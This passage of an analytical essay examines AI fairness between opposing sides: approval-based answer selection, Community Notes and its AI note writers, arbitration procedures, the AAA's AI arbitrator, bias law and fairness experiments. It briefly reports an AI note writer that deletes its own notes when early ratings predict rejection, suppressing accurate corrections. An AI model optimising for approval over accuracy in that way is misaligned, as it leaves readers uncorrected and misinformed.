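An AI can also revise a note until both camps accept it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which an AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI updates it. This process could produce wordings on the frontier that nobody would have proposed at the start.

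### Approval and truth

People can approve of a misleading answer. Suppose a chatbot can say either that Joe Biden won the 2020 election or that people disagree about who won. The plain answer might get 95% approval from Biden voters and 35% from Trump voters, and the evasive one 55% from each. Both answers are on the frontier, but the rule selects the evasive one because its approval is equal. The rule favours evasion more strongly when one side is less willing to accept the truth.

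Stray and colleagues reply that most lasting controversies involve values as well as facts. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and their own study couldn't because they chose issues about values. These objections also won't correct an answer when both sides share a mistake or don't know what the answer has left out.

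Community Notes offers some evidence on questions of fact. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. So notes that both camps approve of can be very reliable, but both camps won't necessarily approve of most accurate notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if they have dozens of ratings. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, similarly concluded that the features that make the program credible also limit its effect on polarising content. A false post without a note stays uncorrected, which helps whoever wrote it.

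AI note writers may make this problem worse. SpaceXAI trained its writer on what people had found helpful, and the writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also removes accurate notes that one side rejects.

A developer could use approval only for questions of value and rely on evidence for questions of fact. That would give the right answer about the 2020 election, but many disputes are partly about whether a question is one of fact or value.

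### Who counts as a side

Stray and colleagues divided people on abortion by whether they thought it should be legal in all or most cases. If they had asked instead whether the government should pay for abortions, the same people would have split differently, and another answer might have won.

They suggest that testers could use population surveys to identify the sides. One method picks a fixed number of positions, k, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five positions, a group needs at least 20% of the population to be guaranteed representation. A group of 6% is guaranteed it only if the tester allows at least 17 positions, which is too many for a readable answer.

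A small group that counts as a side gains a lot from the rule. If opinion splits 80 to 20, each person on the smaller side has four times as much influence on their side's score as a person on the larger side has on theirs. Stray and colleagues see this as protection for minorities, which often have less power. But it would protect a group of cranks just as well, so the threshold for counting as a side matters a lot. Stray and colleagues also address the objection that equal treatment can preserve an unjust status quo. They reply that the parties often dispute which of them is more powerful, so equality is a sensible place to start, though they accept that it may not always be right.

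Community Notes estimates a single scale of viewpoints from the ratings, so it doesn't have to name the sides. In the American pilot, adding a second scale lowered the prediction error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. But *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that a single scale suits American politics and that few researchers have examined how well it works elsewhere. X still used a single scale in 2026, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). In a country that divides over religion as well as economics, the program could publish a note that both the economic left and right like but a religious minority finds insulting.

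Ranking answers by their approval in the least satisfied group would prevent this. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes this method as perhaps the simplest way to find common ground. It protects every group included in the ranking, however small, but someone has to choose which groups to include.

### Withholding approval

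A side can also get a more favourable answer by pretending to dislike a fair one. Suppose a balanced answer would get 70% approval from each side, and an answer slanted towards side A would get 85% from A and 50% from B. If the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides is chosen, the balanced one should win. But if enough people in A claim to dislike it that its approval there falls to 30%, its gap grows to 40 points, and the slanted answer wins with a gap of 35. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side gives the same result, because the slanted answer's 50% from B is higher than the balanced answer's 30% from A.

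Participants in Stray and colleagues' study had little opportunity to do this, since each saw one randomly chosen answer per issue and didn't know the alternatives. Testers could keep these protections and draw a new random sample each time. But if approval scores decided which chatbots the government bought, politicians could still publicly urge their supporters to reject any answer that presented the other side's case.

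Community Notes is easier to manipulate because its raters volunteer and can choose which notes to rate. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted, and other research showing that accounts can fake agreement between the camps. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, decided not to expand its pilot to more countries, partly because it considered the system too vulnerable to manipulation.

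The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues described guarded against this by counting a person's ratings only if at least 66% of their early ratings had matched the program's provisional verdicts. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes together removed about half of the raters. Someone who rejected every good note about their own party would probably fail the test, but so would someone who sincerely thought the verdicts were biased.

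## Choosing an AI arbitrator before the dispute

When the parties rate finished answers, each already knows which answer helps it and can gain by pretending to dislike a fair one. They have much less to gain by pretending if they choose a procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour. Such an agreement also avoids premise (1) of the sceptical argument, that both parties must accept a criterion, because two companies can accept the same arbitrator without agreeing on what a fair award would be.

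### Procedures that need no trust

The simplest example is dividing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann likes both equally, and Ben cares only about chocolate. Ann cuts two pieces of the same size, one of which has 60% of the chocolate, and Ben takes that piece. By their own standards, Ann gets half of the cake's value and Ben gets 60%.

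When Ann cuts and Ben chooses, neither has to trust the other. If Ann cuts unfairly, Ben can take the better piece, so she puts only her own share at risk. If Ben chooses out of spite, Ann still has a piece she values at half. They also don't need to agree on what the pieces are worth.

Some business partners use the same idea in a "shotgun clause". If they fall out, one names a price for a half share of the company, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. A partner who names an unfairly low price may have to sell at it. But the clause fails if everyone knows the other partner can't afford to buy, because the first can then safely name a low price.

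The philosopher John Rawls extended the idea to a whole society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing its basic rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion, so they couldn't write rules that favoured themselves. They wouldn't have to trust each other's motives, because even a completely selfish person would have a reason to protect every position they might end up in.

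Rawls also distinguished dividing a cake from holding a criminal trial. Having one person cut and the other choose reliably produces a fair division, but a trial can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the rules. Arbitration is more like a trial. Whether a builder finished a roof, for example, is a question of fact, and an arbitrator whom both sides chose freely can still get it wrong. Having agreed to the arbitrator beforehand gives the loser a reason to accept the award, but it is not evidence that the award is correct.

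### When the parties can foresee who gains

Suppose two construction companies agree to use an AI arbitrator that decides 70% of close cases for the claimant, the party that brings the claim. If each company is equally likely to be the claimant, each has a 50% chance of winning a close case:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

The arbitrator is partial between claimants and respondents, but neither company gains from this when they sign. Now suppose one of them is a subcontractor that expects to bring 90% of the claims, mostly for unpaid work. Its chance of winning a close case is 66%, and the other company's is 34%. If *q* is a party's chance of being the claimant and *w* is the share of close cases that claimants win, then:

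chance of winning = 0.5 + 2 × (*q* − 0.5) × (*w* − 0.5)

A party has an advantage only if its role is predictable and the arbitrator favours that role. It can exploit the advantage only if it knows about the bias, which testing the arbitrator can reveal. If both parties see the results of a test on 500 old disputes, the one at a disadvantage can refuse or ask for a better price. The danger is that only one of them sees the results. A large insurer can test an AI arbitrator on its own archive of disputes, but a homeowner who has never had a dispute can't. Even a fair choice can become unfair if someone changes the model after the parties sign, but a published commitment to the model would expose the change.

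The parties can best predict which side of a dispute they will be on when one of them writes the contract. An online shop with a million customers knows it will nearly always be the respondent, and its customers either accept the arbitrator it chose or shop elsewhere. They agree because they want the product, so their agreement doesn't show that they think the arbitrator is fair. Letting customers choose from a list would help only if the list included arbitrators that don't favour shops. Having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece works because either person can take either piece, but a customer can't choose to take the shop's place in a dispute.

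Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a similar complaint from lawyers for American workers, who already see employment arbitration as tilted towards employers and whose concerns about bias have grown with AI.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The AAA expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes eventually.

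The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the procedure:

1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the AAA handles the case under its ordinary rules if the parties' contract provides for that.
2. The parties submit their arguments and evidence in turn. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
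3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects that this person is biased, the AAA removes them and the AI picks another.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, takes comments from the human arbitrator and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The human approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the final award.

Parties who agree to the rules consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The AAA's web page instead emphasises that only the human decides the case. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the human's role would be small if arbitrators nearly always signed the AI's draft unchanged. The parties can't check whether the arbitrator changed the draft in their own case because they never see it.

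Parties are supposed to choose the procedure before they know their positions in a dispute. They can agree to the AI arbitrator in their original contract, but they usually choose it after the dispute has begun, when each knows its role and its evidence. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI to predict an outcome from one side's submission before anyone files a claim. A claimant could use it to find out whether the AI predicts a win, and propose AI arbitration only if it does. A respondent who suspects this has a good reason to refuse, even if the arbitrator is impartial.

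### Use and challenges in 2026

The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said in January that the association had been flooded with requests to use the tool, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had issued no awards by March, partly because both sides have to consent. No court appears to have ruled on one of its awards by early December.

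Courts have heard complaints about human arbitrators who used AI without the parties' agreement. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the use of AI.

A Quebec court ruled on an arbitrator's use of AI in April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a claim for C$1,225,000 that a sole arbitrator had dismissed as too late. Every legal authority in his award was fictitious. He said he had written the reasoning himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The judge concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision, annulled the award and told the parties to appoint someone else.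 The judge did not need to find that the arbitrator favoured either side. The parties had agreed to his judgment, and agreeing on a procedure in advance does not protect them if the arbitrator secretly replaces it.

A California bill that passed the state Senate 39–0 went further. As of July, it barred arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The AAA opposed it. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, the bill still restricted delegation by arbitrators as it neared enactment. Such a ban protects employees who never had a real choice of arbitrator, but it could also stop two construction companies from choosing a process they both want. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban might conflict with federal law, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration.

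### The fair-minded observer

A party may agree to an arbitrator and still be convinced, after losing, that it was biased. English courts judge such complaints from the viewpoint of a fair-minded and informed observer. Under *Porter v Magill* (2001), if that observer would see a real possibility of bias, the decision-maker must withdraw, or a court may set the decision aside.

The case concerned Shirley Porter, a former leader of Westminster City Council in London, who had used the sale of council homes to win votes. The auditor investigating her, John Magill, had announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, and she argued that this showed he had made up his mind. The House of Lords thought the press conference unwise but rejected her argument because the observer would not see a real possibility of bias, whether or not Porter herself was convinced.

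A complainant has to show only a "real possibility" of bias, which is easier than proving bias and doesn't require showing what was in the decision-maker's mind. But the observer who judges that possibility must be informed, and would need to know a lot about an AI arbitrator to meet that requirement.

The observer would first need to know how the AI learnt to decide cases. If past arbitrators had favoured general contractors over subcontractors, an AI trained on their awards could do the same. Win rates alone wouldn't show whether it did, because subcontractors might bring stronger claims, so the observer would also want to test whether the AI's decisions change when the parties' roles in the construction project are swapped.

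The observer would also need to know who operates the AI and who can change how it works. The AAA developed its tool with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. The AAA's rules let both the AAA and the human arbitrator "review or direct the AI as needed". The observer would want a record of any such intervention, and would want to know whether McKinsey or the supplier of the underlying language model had a stake in the dispute.

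The operator's clients matter because some bring it much more business than others. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), reports that strong interest from "long-standing customers" helped ease AAA executive Frank Rossi's doubts about the AI arbitrator. Wanting to serve regular customers is normal for a business and doesn't show that the tool favours them. But if a company with hundreds of AAA cases faces a builder with one, the observer should know about the company's other cases and how the AI decided them.

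The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), where a human arbitrator had accepted another appointment from the insurer Chubb in a related case without telling Halliburton. The court held that he should have disclosed it, but that a fair-minded observer would not see a real possibility of bias in the circumstances. An AI arbitrator could hear hundreds of related cases at once, so its operator would have far more to disclose.

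The AAA's human reviewer would reassure the observer about some of these risks, especially since a party can have the reviewer replaced. But the parties have no equivalent way under the rules to object to the AI, which also chooses the reviewer. A careful human might correct an obvious error in the draft and still miss a slight bias that shows only across many cases. I expect the observer would be satisfied more easily in a dispute between two occasional users than in one between a regular customer and a newcomer.

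Agreeing to an arbitrator can also limit later complaints. Mayer Brown explain that in England, a party that takes part without objecting loses the right to challenge an award, unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. An operator therefore has a reason to disclose awkward facts early, because a party that carries on after learning them will find it hard to challenge the award.

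### Impartiality under European human rights law

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Since *Piersack v Belgium* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights has distinguished between subjective and objective impartiality. A judge is subjectively impartial if they have no personal bias, which the court presumes until someone proves otherwise. For objective impartiality, the court considers whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt.

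Piersack was a murder defendant whose presiding judge had previously run the section of the prosecutor's office that handled his case. Nobody had shown that the judge was biased against him, but the court found a violation because the judge's former job gave good reason to doubt his impartiality.

The objective approach suits an AI arbitrator better, since nobody has to establish whether the model has a hidden preference. A court can look at who controls the model, who pays the operator and whether an independent person can overrule the result. An operator could meet this standard and still have a biased model, just as a judge with no connection to a case can be prejudiced.

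In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the court held that the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely given up her rights under Article 6 by accepting sports arbitration, because she could not otherwise compete professionally. It then examined the arbitration tribunal and, by a majority, found it sufficiently independent and impartial, even though sports organisations influenced the list of arbitrators. By the same reasoning, a compulsory AI arbitration clause would not by itself prevent a party from complaining about bias.

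### Whether people see AI judges as fair

Experiments on AI judges measure whether people think a procedure is fair, which can differ from whether it is impartial. The largest set of these experiments is in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Americans read about a man who lost a legal decision made by either a human or an algorithm, with or without a hearing, and with reasoning that was either easy or hard to understand. They then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

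The first experiment, with 1,710 participants, covered bail, a prison sentence and a refund for a camera. The second, with 5,086 participants, covered only bail.

| Effect on the fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable instead of opaque reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

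A hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human, even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, a hearing and understandable reasoning together added about 0.58 points, enough to cancel the algorithm's disadvantage. An AI judge with both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge with neither, but less fair than a human judge with both.

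Chen and colleagues attributed about 29% of the gap to people thinking the algorithm was less accurate and 27% to people thinking it was less thorough, but only 2% to people thinking John had less chance to make his case. These estimates depend on a strong assumption that can't be tested with the data, but they suggest that evidence of accuracy might reassure people more than a friendlier interface would.

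None of this shows whether either judge was impartial. An operator could add a hearing to a biased system and get higher fairness ratings without removing the bias. The AAA's procedure has no live hearing, but parties can correct the AI's summaries, which may make them feel partly heard.

Other experiments published in 2022 distinguished more directly between considering a decision-maker impartial and preferring it. Participants imagined applying for a job and rated an AI as more impartial than a human manager, yet 77% wanted the human to decide. They also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant said a machine would not take their charm into account.

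In a follow-up, 369 people chose between a human decision-maker with a known bias and an AI that ignored characteristics such as race and gender. The human was chosen by 63% of participants when the bias favoured them and by 19% when it went against them. This suggests that many people prefer a decision-maker who favours them to an impartial one.

Among participants who knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI. This is encouraging for agreements made before a dispute, when parties may also not know whom a bias would favor. But the participants had been told that the AI was impartial, and real parties would have to find that out for themselves.

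The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey of people who work in arbitration, in which those who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Using AI may have increased their trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it. The association sells an AI arbitrator, so it has an interest in promoting the first explanation. Neither explanation would show that the AI treats claimants and respondents alike.
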